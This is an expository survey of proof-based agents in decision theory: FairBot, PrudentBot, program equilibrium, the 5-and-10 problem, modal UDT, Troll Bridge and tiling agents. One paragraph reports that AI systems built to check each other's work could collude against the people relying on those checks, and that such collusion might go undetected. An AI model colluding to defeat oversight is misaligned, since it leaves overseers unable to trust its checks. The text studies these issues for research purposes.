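Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so a player who switches to another program can't get the 3 points. They can get at most the 2 points they already have.

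Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection by guaranteeing that each program has a proof of the other's cooperation to find. Without such a proof, both would defect, as their code requires. The agents end up taking whichever action requires a proof. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default, so two FairBots cooperate. Two agents with the opposite rule would defect if they could prove that their opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. The same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect.

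The two FairBots don't have to use the same formal system. Suppose one searches for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but both contain all of PA, and this fact is provable in PA. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable in PA, both searches will succeed and both programs will cooperate. This is line 4 again, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate. In general, two FairBots cooperate if their systems both include everything provable in some third system that satisfies Löb's theorem and is strong enough to formalize this argument.

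FairBot can be exploited if its proof system is consistent but has a false axiom. Suppose it uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent is a program that cooperates if PA proves 0=1 and defects otherwise. FairBot's system proves that the program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. If PA is in fact consistent, the program defects and FairBot gets 0 points.

### From FairBot to PrudentBot

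FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. This earns it 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues wanted an agent that would take the extra point and still cooperate with FairBot and with itself. Their solution is PrudentBot:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
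    else:
        return D
```

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA is sound, as it does for FairBot. The second condition tests whether the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates with every program.

As a modal formula, PrudentBot is

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

When X is CooperateBot, the first box is always true, so only the DefectBot check matters. "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is false at every level, so we can replace it with ⊥:

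| Level | ¬□⊥ → ⊥ | □(¬□⊥ → ⊥) | PrudentBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true, since ¬□⊥ is false | true, since there are no lower levels | true |
| 1 | false | true, since the conditional is true at 0 | true |
| 2 | false | false, since the conditional is false at 1 | false |
| 3 and above | false | false | false |

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3 points. It defects because PA+1 has no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Ruling out such a proof requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, so PrudentBot's action settles only at level 2, and proving that it defects takes PA+2.

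To work out the match against FairBot, we first need to know how FairBot plays against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 on.

| Level | ¬□⊥ | FairBot defects against DefectBot | DefectBot check | PrudentBot cooperates | FairBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 2 and above | true | true | true | true | true |

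The conditional inside the DefectBot check is true at every level, because its "if" part is false at level 0 and its "then" part is true from level 1 on. The check is therefore always true, and without it PrudentBot's formula is the same as FairBot's. So PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate for the same reason two FairBots do.

PrudentBot's match against itself works out the same way. Against DefectBot, PrudentBot's formula reduces to □⊥, as FairBot's does, so a copy of PrudentBot passes the DefectBot check at every level. The remaining condition is p ↔ □p, so PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

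It may seem odd that the DefectBot check uses a stronger system than the rest of the program. Suppose we run it in PA instead. Against a copy, the check becomes □¬□⊥, which means that PA proves its own consistency:

| Level | ¬□⊥ | □¬□⊥ | The modified PrudentBot cooperates with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true, since there are no lower levels | true |
| 1 | true | false, since ¬□⊥ is false at 0 | false |
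| 2 and above | true | false | false |

The modified PrudentBot defects against both itself and FairBot because PA can't prove that either of them defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot's DefectBot check could also use a system stronger than PA+1. According to Barasz and colleagues, this lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. For example, take a PrudentBot that uses PA+1 for its first condition and PA+2 for its DefectBot check. It defects against DefectBot unless PA+1 is inconsistent, but PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so the original PrudentBot's check fails and the two versions defect against each other. If the original used PA+2 for its DefectBot check, they would cooperate. PrudentBot is therefore more sensitive than FairBot to the opponent's choice of formal system.

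Here is what each program scores against the others, with the payoffs from the start of the section:

| Points for | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In every column, PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three.

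### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

PrudentBot's reliance on DefectBot is inelegant, but Barasz and colleagues proved that no rank-0 modal agent, which looks only at how its opponent acts towards it, can do the same job. If X is a rank-0 modal agent and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

Since X has rank 0, its action is given by a formula φ(p), where p is the statement that the opponent cooperates with X. Against CooperateBot, p is ⊤, so X's action is φ(⊤). Against FairBot, p is □X(FairBot), because FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that X does. We assumed that PA proves X(FairBot), so PA also proves □X(FairBot), which makes p equivalent to ⊤. X therefore takes the same action against both opponents. An agent whose action depends only on how its opponent acts towards it cannot distinguish a FairBot that provably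 cooperates from a program that cooperates unconditionally.

The theorem covers every case of mutual cooperation, because FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates. It does not cover one-sided cooperation. For example, the rank-0 agent with the formula ¬□p cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. It defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects against it, so nobody would want to submit it.

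### Is there a best agent?

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X's source code and cooperates with everything else. This result isn't very informative, since the opponent is designed to punish one particular program. Modal agents can't target a program this way because they can't inspect each other's code. Even among them, Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to optimality and give an example of each.

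TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another that does the reverse. Each of the two therefore does worse than the other against some modal opponent.

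JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. This is also FairBot's condition for cooperating with X, so JustBot and FairBot always take the same action, and no modal agent can exploit either of them. But a program that checks source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. JustBot will cooperate with this program and get nothing. JustBot and FairBot would rate equally under a standard that only considers matches between modal agents, even though only FairBot is safe against programs that aren't modal agents.

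WaitFairBot is a family of agents, one for each number K. The Kth member cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. In a table, "PA+K is consistent" is false from level 0 to level K, so WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot at those levels. Suppose its opponent is a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. The opponent's action against DefectBot stops changing by some level, and if K is at least that high, the opponent defects at level K. PA+K therefore cannot prove that the opponent cooperates, so WaitFairBot defects at every higher level as well.

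A stronger proof system only raises the value of K at which FairBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot. The ordinary FairBot fails when K is 0. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 succeeds when K is 0 but fails when K is 1. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails once K is large enough.

Barasz and colleagues leave open the possibility of a useful definition of optimality. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one would expect to meet, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal account of "naturally". They add that a slightly richer framework, such as one with quantifiers over agents, might remove some of the obstacles.

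### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

The case for PrudentBot over FairBot rests on the extra point PrudentBot gets by exploiting CooperateBot. One could argue that FairBot is right not to exploit a program that always cooperates, but Barasz and colleagues reply that this treats CooperateBot too much like a person. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, though this is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, but nobody thinks the patient should infect their friends to repay the virus.

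The argument works if the payoffs include everything the player cares about. Someone who cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends would have different payoffs, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues make this point, and add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. CooperateBot cannot predict its opponent's behaviour or adapt to it.

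But exploiting CooperateBot can lower an agent's score if other agents take it into account. One such agent cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. This agent and FairBot cooperate with each other and get 2 points each, while this agent and PrudentBot both defect and get 1 point each. The agent is no stranger than PrudentBot, whose choice also depends on how its opponent treats a third program. Whether FairBot or PrudentBot scores higher overall depends on how common such agents are compared with CooperateBots.

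The DefectBot check is also an imperfect test for opponents that cooperate unconditionally. A program that defects against DefectBot's exact code and cooperates with every other program will pass it. PrudentBot cooperates with this program and gets 2 points, although it could have got 3 by defecting.

### What the results imply for real agents

Barasz and colleagues say these theorems do not yet show that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even versions with limited searches might need impossibly long computations. The researchers see no direct implications for people, who can read each other's minds only very roughly. Governments and companies may be closer analogues, but applying the results to them wouldn't be straightforward either. In the researchers' view, the theorems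 show that a better approach to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop version of the same work, defends the setting as a limiting case. Real agents usually have some information about each other that standard game theory ignores, and agents with shared source code have the most. That is a good reason to study the setting, but it doesn't establish how much of the cooperation remains when agents know less.

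Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, raise two practical objections to program equilibrium: no algorithm can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs, and trivial changes to the code can break the equilibrium. The first is true, but FairBot doesn't need to verify every program, because it defects whenever it has no proof. As a result, it will sometimes defect against a program that would have cooperated. The second objection, about trivial changes, applies to CliqueBot but not to FairBot. They also point out that neural networks consist of millions of opaque parameters. This is harder to answer, because a proof about an opponent has to start from a readable description of what it does.

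The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unusually easy in that it has one obvious outcome for both players to aim for. In games with several good outcomes, the players must also agree on one. Barasz and colleagues say that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, and do nothing to solve that problem. With more than two players, coalitions may also form. It is easy to imagine two transparent agents agreeing to cooperate, but much less clear how three would divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees.

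Finally, cooperation between the players may be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems meant to check each other's work. If each system has an incentive to report the other but both do better when neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means collusion against the people who rely on the checks. Levine warns that humans might be unable to detect this collusion between systems that can read each other's code.

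## Modelling a single choice: agents that prove things about their own action

FairBot and PrudentBot choose by proving things about another program. An agent that faces a choice alone has to prove things about its own action instead, because its payoff depends on what it does. The new difficulty is that if the agent can prove it won't take some action, it can also prove that the action would lead to disaster, or to anything else, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.

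### The basic procedure

Slepnev's agent from 2010 takes the action with the largest payoff it can prove. His test case in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* was Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about two boxes. One box always contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The agent can take the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). In a world made of code, the predictor can simply be another call to the agent:

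```
world():
    prediction = agent()
    second_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return second_box
    else:
        return second_box + 1000
```

Both calls return the same value, so it is easy to prove, without analysing the code of agent(), that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1 and receives 1,000,000.

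The agent returns only one value, so one of these theorems has a false "if" part. The procedure still works because the agent acts on the theorem with the largest payoff, which makes that theorem's "if" part true. If the agent found a proof that returning 2 yields a billion, it would return 2 and get much less. The formal system would then have proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do.

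Soundness stops the agent from overrating the action it takes, but the agent can still underrate the others, as one reader pointed out under the post. If the agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 1,000, it will take action 2 and get 1,000, but there is no guarantee that action 1 would have yielded 5.

Slepnev presented his procedure as a formal version of ideas by Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky. It is usually considered a form of updateless decision theory (UDT), Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the policy with the best expected result, given that its algorithm follows that policy.

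### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the world's code. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a March 2012 post by Slepnev, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that a valid proof can lead such an agent to take the $5 bill.

The following example is simplified from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The agent searches for a proof of φ. If it finds one, it takes 5; otherwise, it takes 10.

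One would expect the search to fail, since taking 10 yields 10. But consider what happens if φ has a proof:

1. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half of φ is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So φ is true.

PA can carry out this argument from the source code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it proves φ, and the agent takes 5.

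We can also get this from an equation. Let p mean that the agent takes 5. The first half of φ is true whatever the agent does. The second half is true only if the agent doesn't take 10, because taking 10 would yield 10 and not 0. So φ is equivalent to p, and the agent's definition p ↔ □φ becomes

p ↔ □p.

This is the equation for FairBot playing against a copy of itself. The reasoning that leads FairBot to cooperate with its copy also leads the agent to take the smaller bill.

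Everything PA has proved here is true. It proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", and also "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10". They would contradict each other only if the agent took 10. Together they imply that the agent doesn't take 10, which is true. The proof of φ is spurious, meaning that it is valid but available only because the agent won't take the action it makes look worse. As *Embedded Agency* notes, further thought doesn't help, because the agent's choice keeps the conclusion true.

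### Why the search order matters

*Embedded Agency* says this example cheats slightly, because the agent takes 10 by default and only looks for a reason to take 5. A fairer design would look for any proof about what each action yields, and then take the better action. That agent's choice can depend on which proofs it finds first.

If the agent looks at short proofs first, it will take the $10, because it is easy to prove what each bill yields. But a spurious proof can be shorter than an ordinary one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world that runs a long computation before it pays out the $10. An ordinary proof that taking $10 yields $10 has to trace this computation, but the spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never takes that branch. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may therefore take $5. If the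 long computation returned $0 instead of $10, the agent might take $5 for the same spurious reason and be right by accident.

The main example in that post is an agent that receives a proof from another program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The other program searches specifically for a proof that taking 5 is best. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, so the agent receives it, finds no error and takes 5. Receiving only valid arguments therefore doesn't make an agent safe, because someone who chooses which valid arguments it sees can steer it to a bad action.

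Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, worked out exactly when the order causes trouble. In his model, the agent tries the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. What it records depends on whether PA proves that the agent won't take the action:

- If PA proves this, every payoff is provable for that action, so the agent records the first payoff it tries.
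- If not, only the true payoff is provable, so the agent records that.

Suppose the agent tries the value 5 first when it considers the $5 bill, and 0 first when it considers the $10 bill. It always records 5 for the $5 bill. For the $10 bill, it records 0 if PA proves that it will take the $5 bill, and 10 otherwise. So it takes the $5 bill exactly when PA proves that it does, which is p ↔ □p again.

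With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better action is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff it tries for the worse action. A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs can rule this out only by having the agent try the highest possible payoff first for every action.

The derivation also depends on the agent's search order. PA must prove that if there is a proof that taking 10 yields 0, the agent will find it before any proof of a different payoff for 10. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous. It is also hard to avoid in an agent that has its own source code.

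### Repairs and their costs

One repair is for the agent to search by payoff, looking first for an action that provably yields the highest payoff, then for one that yields the next highest, and so on. A spurious proof that taking 10 yields 0 does no harm, because the agent finds the proof that taking 10 yields 10 before it considers a payoff of 0. Slepnev's original procedure has the same protection, because it collects all the theorems before choosing the largest payoff. But it needs a limit on proof length to stop, and if the limit is too low, the agent will miss the proof it needs. In a later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011), he objected that this limit is a "magic constant" that can't be derived from the world program.

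That post gives a different repair, due to Nesov. Before the agent considers any payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. People in the field call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose PA proved that taking 10 yields 0. Since PA also proves that taking 10 yields 10, it would prove that the agent doesn't take 10. The rule would then make the agent take an action that PA had proved it doesn't take, so PA would be unsound. Hence, if PA is sound, the agent finds only the ordinary theorems and takes 10.

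A table of levels shows how the rule works. With p for "the agent takes 5" again, and assuming it checks the $5 bill first, its equation is p ↔ □¬p:

| Level | □¬p | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true, since there are no lower levels | 5 |
| 1 | false, since p is true at 0 | 10 |
| 2 and above | false | 10 |

The agent takes 10, but proving this requires PA+1. In PA we can prove only that it takes 5 if and only if PA is inconsistent. The rule protects the agent by making its action unprovable in the system it reasons in.

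Searching by payoff has the same effect. "If I take 5, I get 10" is equivalent to "I don't take 5". An agent that starts with the payoff of 10 and considers the $5 bill first will therefore take 5 if it can prove that it won't, so its equation is also p ↔ □¬p. This is why Benson-Tilsen summarises his result as "playing chicken is the only way to win", at least for simple agents that know their search order.

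He doesn't find the chicken rule wholly satisfactory. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and an agent able to rewrite its code might not keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

The chicken rule also creates a practical problem, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. Slepnev solved this by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts, and therefore whether any sentence has a proof. The agent then needs no limit on proof length. It is also optimal in a clear sense, because if the formal system proves that some action is best, the agent takes it. No computer can implement a halting oracle, but we make the same idealisation in our equations.

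An agent that reasons in a stronger system can still find spurious proofs. Löb's theorem holds for PA+1 too, so an agent that takes 5 if PA+1 proves φ will still take 5. A stronger system helps when PA is too weak to prove what the actions yield. Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent, and action 2 pays $10 if it isn't. PA can't prove which action pays, so an agent that uses PA has to use a default, whereas PA+1 proves that action 1 pays.

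### Modal UDT

Slepnev later restated his agent in provability logic. This version, called modal UDT, searches by payoff and has no separate chicken rule:

```
for each payoff u, from highest to lowest:
    for each action a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "if I take a, I get u":
            take a
take the first action
```

*From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial, explains how to turn such a program into formulas. Each question to the oracle becomes a box. The world's formulas can mention the agent's action outside a box because the world can run the agent. The agent can't run the world that contains it, so its formulas mention the world only inside boxes. This makes the agent's formulas fully modalized, so we can solve the equations with a table, as we did for games.

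In the tutorial's example, the world returns 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent first looks for a proof that action 1 yields 10, which follows directly from the world's code, so it takes action 1. PA can also prove that the agent takes action 1, and hence that action 2 yields 10, or 0, or anything else. These theorems are harmless because the agent has already acted.

### When modal UDT is optimal

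Modal UDT gets the best possible result in a large class of decision problems if it uses a suitable formal system. A decision problem is extensional if the payoff depends only on the action and not on the program that chose it, and provably extensional if GL proves this. The optimality theorem covers provably extensional problems that have finitely many actions and payoffs and are expressed in the language of GL. For each such problem, there is a true sentence T such that modal UDT does as well as any agent can if it searches for proofs in PA plus T.

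To prove the theorem, let T list the payoff that each action actually yields. Since the problem is provably extensional, PA plus T proves "if I take a, I get u" for the best action a and its payoff u. The agent searches from the highest payoff down, so it stops at this theorem at the latest. If it first found a proof that some action yields more than u, it would take that action and, since PA plus T is sound, receive that higher payoff. But no action yields more than u, so there is no such proof.

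T is a true sentence of GL without letters, so its value in the table is "true" from some level N onward, and PA+N proves T. Modal UDT therefore does as well as possible if it uses PA+N for a large enough N, and we don't have to add the payoffs by hand.

The theorem guarantees that each problem has a suitable system, but it does not provide a single system that works for all of them. Someone has to choose a system strong enough for the problem at hand, and the theorem doesn't give the agent a way to do this.

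### Problems that defeat modal UDT

No agent does best in every extensional problem. For any agent X, we can construct a problem with two actions that gives a payoff of 5 for the action X takes and 10 for the other. The payoff depends only on the action, but X always gets 5. This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma opponent that defects against one particular program, but the payoff here depends on X's action instead of its source code.

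Let X be modal UDT with PA, and let p mean that X takes action 1. PA proves that X gets 5 whatever it does, so "if I take action 1, I get 10" is equivalent to ¬p, and "if I take action 2, I get 10" is equivalent to p. X looks for proofs of these in turn. If neither is provable, it takes action 1, because "if I take action 1, I get 5" is provable.

| Level | □¬p | □p | X takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | action 1 |
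| 1 | false, since p is true at 0 | true | action 2 |
| 2 and above | false | false, since p is false at 1 | action 1 |

X takes action 1 and gets 5, while a program that always takes action 2 gets 10. Since the outcome settles at level 2, PA+2 proves that X takes action 1. Modal UDT with PA+2 therefore takes action 2 and gets 10, as the optimality theorem leads us to expect. But we can construct a similar problem that defeats this stronger version.

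It is debatable how much this counts against modal UDT. The version with PA+2 wins because it can prove something that X can't, not because it makes better use of the same information. X also couldn't have got 10 by choosing differently, since the problem compares X's action with itself.

A more worrying problem makes the payoff depend on what PA proves about the agent. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it pays 0. If PA is sound, this exception can never apply to an agent that takes action 1. A program that always takes action 1 does get 10, but modal UDT with PA takes action 2:

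| Level | PA proves that the agent won't take action 1 | Modal UDT takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true, since there are no lower levels | action 1 | 0 |
| 1 | false, since the agent takes action 1 at 0 | action 2 | 5 |
| 2 and above | false | action 2 | 5 |

At level 0, every search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1. But the exception also holds there, so it gets 0. At higher levels, the agent can't prove that action 1 yields 10, because this is false at level 0. It then takes action 2.

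The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets 0. PA therefore proves "if I take action 1, I get 0", although it doesn't prove that the agent won't take action 1. Searching by payoff prevents that second proof, as the chicken rule does, but it does so by making the agent take action 1 in a situation where PA is inconsistent. The payoff PA proves for action 1 is therefore based only on that situation.

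The optimality theorem doesn't cover this problem because its payoffs depend on more than the action. Modal UDT with PA+1 takes action 1 and gets 10. If we change the exception to depend on what PA+1 proves, modal UDT with PA+1 fails too.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. An agent can stay where it is and get 0, or cross a bridge guarded by a troll. If it crosses, it gets 10, unless PA is inconsistent, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The troll is meant to punish agents that cross because of faulty reasoning.

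Take an agent that crosses exactly when PA proves "if I cross, I get 10". We can show in PA that crossing would be a disaster:

1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
2. PA can check that proof and the agent's code, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10. Since it gets 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency.
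4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

PA therefore proves "if I cross, I get −10". If PA is sound, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays. Modal UDT with PA does the same. In its table, it crosses at level 0, where PA is inconsistent, and stays at every other level. Yet if PA is consistent, as we believe, a program that always crosses gets 10.

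On one reading, the agent makes a mistake. The consistency of PA is a fact about arithmetic that crossing a bridge can't change. The proof starts from the fact that the agent crosses and infers a fault in the system that recommended crossing, but it doesn't describe any way for the crossing to make PA inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* takes this view of a close variant, where the risky action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and the safe action pays 5. The agent takes the safe action, but the post argues that we should trust our intuition that the risky action wouldn't have paid 0.

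*Embedded Agency* gives an example that doesn't involve logic. An agent almost always takes the left path. It knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that such damage would have many other bad effects. It concludes that going right is bad, and goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, something has gone wrong in its reasoning.

On the other reading, the problem is unfair, because the troll punishes the agent for how it reasons. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes an extreme case he calls "mind police", in which a powerful being destroys every agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. These agents will do badly however good the theory is, so we can't judge it by their failure. If Troll Bridge is a problem of this kind, we shouldn't hold the result against the agent.

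It is hard to call the troll as described unfair. It checks whether PA is consistent, not the agent's code, so any two agents that cross get the same payoff. The problem is therefore extensional, and modal UDT with PA+1 crosses and gets 10. A troll that tests the consistency of whichever system the agent uses looks less fair, and it keeps every version of modal UDT from crossing. But if these systems are all consistent, even this troll never blows up a bridge, and every agent that crosses gets 10.

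Staying might still be reasonable as a precaution. PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies only on PA has no proof that the bridge is safe. But the agent also stays because it has a proof that crossing would be harmful, and that reason looks wrong.

### What would happen if the agent did otherwise?

The repairs change which proofs the agent finds or acts on, but they don't explain what is wrong with "if I take 10, I get 0", which is true and provable when the agent takes 5. We want the agent to use a counterfactual instead, a statement about what would happen if it took an action that it doesn't take. According to *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the bigger problem is that nobody can say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one.

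In the comments on that post, a reader suggested that a conditional is silly if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part or prove its "then" part. Slepnev replied that one could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The variant of Troll Bridge with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 raises another difficulty. PA proves that if the agent takes the risky action, it gets 0, but PA can't prove that the agent won't take that action, so the test can't dismiss the conditional for having an easily refuted "if" part. The post that presents this variant uses it to argue against a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about logical counterfactuals.

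We could instead avoid proofs about the agent by replacing the call to agent() in the world's code with each possible action in turn, running the resulting programs, and choosing the action with the best result. This gives the right answer in the 5-and-10 problem. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, works in a similar way. Soares and Fallenstein explain that one can formalise it with a causal graph in which a single node represents the agent's action.

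This method fails if the world depends on the agent in more than one place. In Newcomb's problem, if we replace only the second call to agent() and leave the prediction as it is, taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, and an agent that reasons this way ends up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. We could replace both calls, but the predictor might use a program with different code that always returns the same value as agent(). One participant in the discussion of the halting-oracle post observed that if we could already find every instance of the agent in the world, we would have solved the problem that the replacement was meant to solve. A proof-based agent can prove that the predictor's program is equivalent to its own, which is the main reason to let an agent reason about its own action despite the risk of spurious proofs.

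*Embedded Agency* lists logical counterfactuals among the open problems of decision theory. The problem is how an agent should reason about taking action B if it can prove that it will take action A. Most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't apply, because they concern things that are false but possible, and it is logically impossible for a deterministic agent with known code to take a different action. An agent that uses probabilities has a version of the same problem, since it can't condition on an action it assigns probability zero.

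## Modelling self-modification: when an agent must trust its successor

The agents described so far make one choice and don't change their code. An agent that can rewrite itself or build another agent also has to judge how its successor will choose. A proof-based agent would have to prove that its successor's choices will be good, and the obvious way to prove this fails because of Löb's theorem.

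Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report is about "Vingean reflection", their term for reasoning about one's own smarter successors. When MIRI released the report, it explained that artificial agents that can improve themselves may far surpass human intelligence, and that whether the result is good for people then depends partly on how reliably the first agent reasoned about the later ones.

### Agents that build agents

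Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the basic model in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent A has a goal and takes an action only if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the action serves the goal. If A finds no such proof, it does nothing, which we can assume is harmless. One action A can consider is building a successor B that has the same goal and follows the same rule. Self-modification is the case where B replaces A.

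One would expect A to build B, since B will do only what A's own rule allows. If A refuses, it is unlikely to approve an improved version of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls agents that approve agents very similar to themselves "tiling" agents, because each generation repeats the pattern of the one before, like tiles on a floor.

If A had to work out and check everything B will do, it would have to do all of B's thinking in advance, and there would be little reason to build B. A successor is useful because it will deal with situations that A hasn't considered and find proofs that A hasn't found. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean principle", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters much smarter than their author. The principle says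 that a model of trust must allow for a successor whose actions its builder can't predict. A therefore has to rely on a general fact about B, and the obvious one is that B acts only on proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let S(b) be the sentence "b serves the goal". A tries to approve B as follows:

1. B takes an action b only if PA proves S(b). A can prove this from B's code.
2. A has to show that whatever B does serves the goal. So for every action b that B might take, A needs S(b).
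3. To get from step 1 to step 2, A needs PA to prove □S(b) → S(b) for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □S(b) → S(b) only if it proves S(b).

So A can complete this argument only if PA proves that every action serves the goal, in which case A's rule would allow every action, including any that wreck the goal. If PA is sound and some action open to B is harmful, PA can't prove the conditional for that action, so A doesn't build B, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

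*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a smaller model in which a single bad option causes the trouble. Someone either offers a program X chocolate or shows it the source code of a program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those programs accept says yes to chocolate, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. X can look up whether PA proves any given sentence.

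Suppose X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, X accepts only winners, so X is a winner too. But X rejects a copy of itself. Take a program N that always refuses chocolate and is therefore a loser. If PA proved that X is a winner, it would also prove that X doesn't accept N, and therefore that PA has no proof of "N is a winner". Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA would then have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do this if it is consistent.

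The copy is exactly as good as X. X can accept some simpler successors, such as a program that accepts chocolate but no successors of its own. X can't accept a successor that relies on PA as X does.

### Weaker successors

A can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. Let the goal be that a certain kind of accident never happens, and call an action safe if no accident follows it. An agent that uses PA+10 can reason like this:

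1. Suppose an accident would follow action b. PA could then prove it by tracing what happens up to the accident.
2. If PA+9 also proved that b is safe, PA+9 would be inconsistent.
3. But PA+9 is consistent, by an axiom of PA+10.
4. So if PA+9 proves that b is safe, b is safe.

The argument works for every b, so the agent can build a successor that acts on proofs in PA+9 without knowing what the successor will do. That successor can build one that uses PA+8, and so on down to the tenth, which uses plain PA. The tenth has no consistency axiom left, so it can't approve an eleventh that also uses PA.

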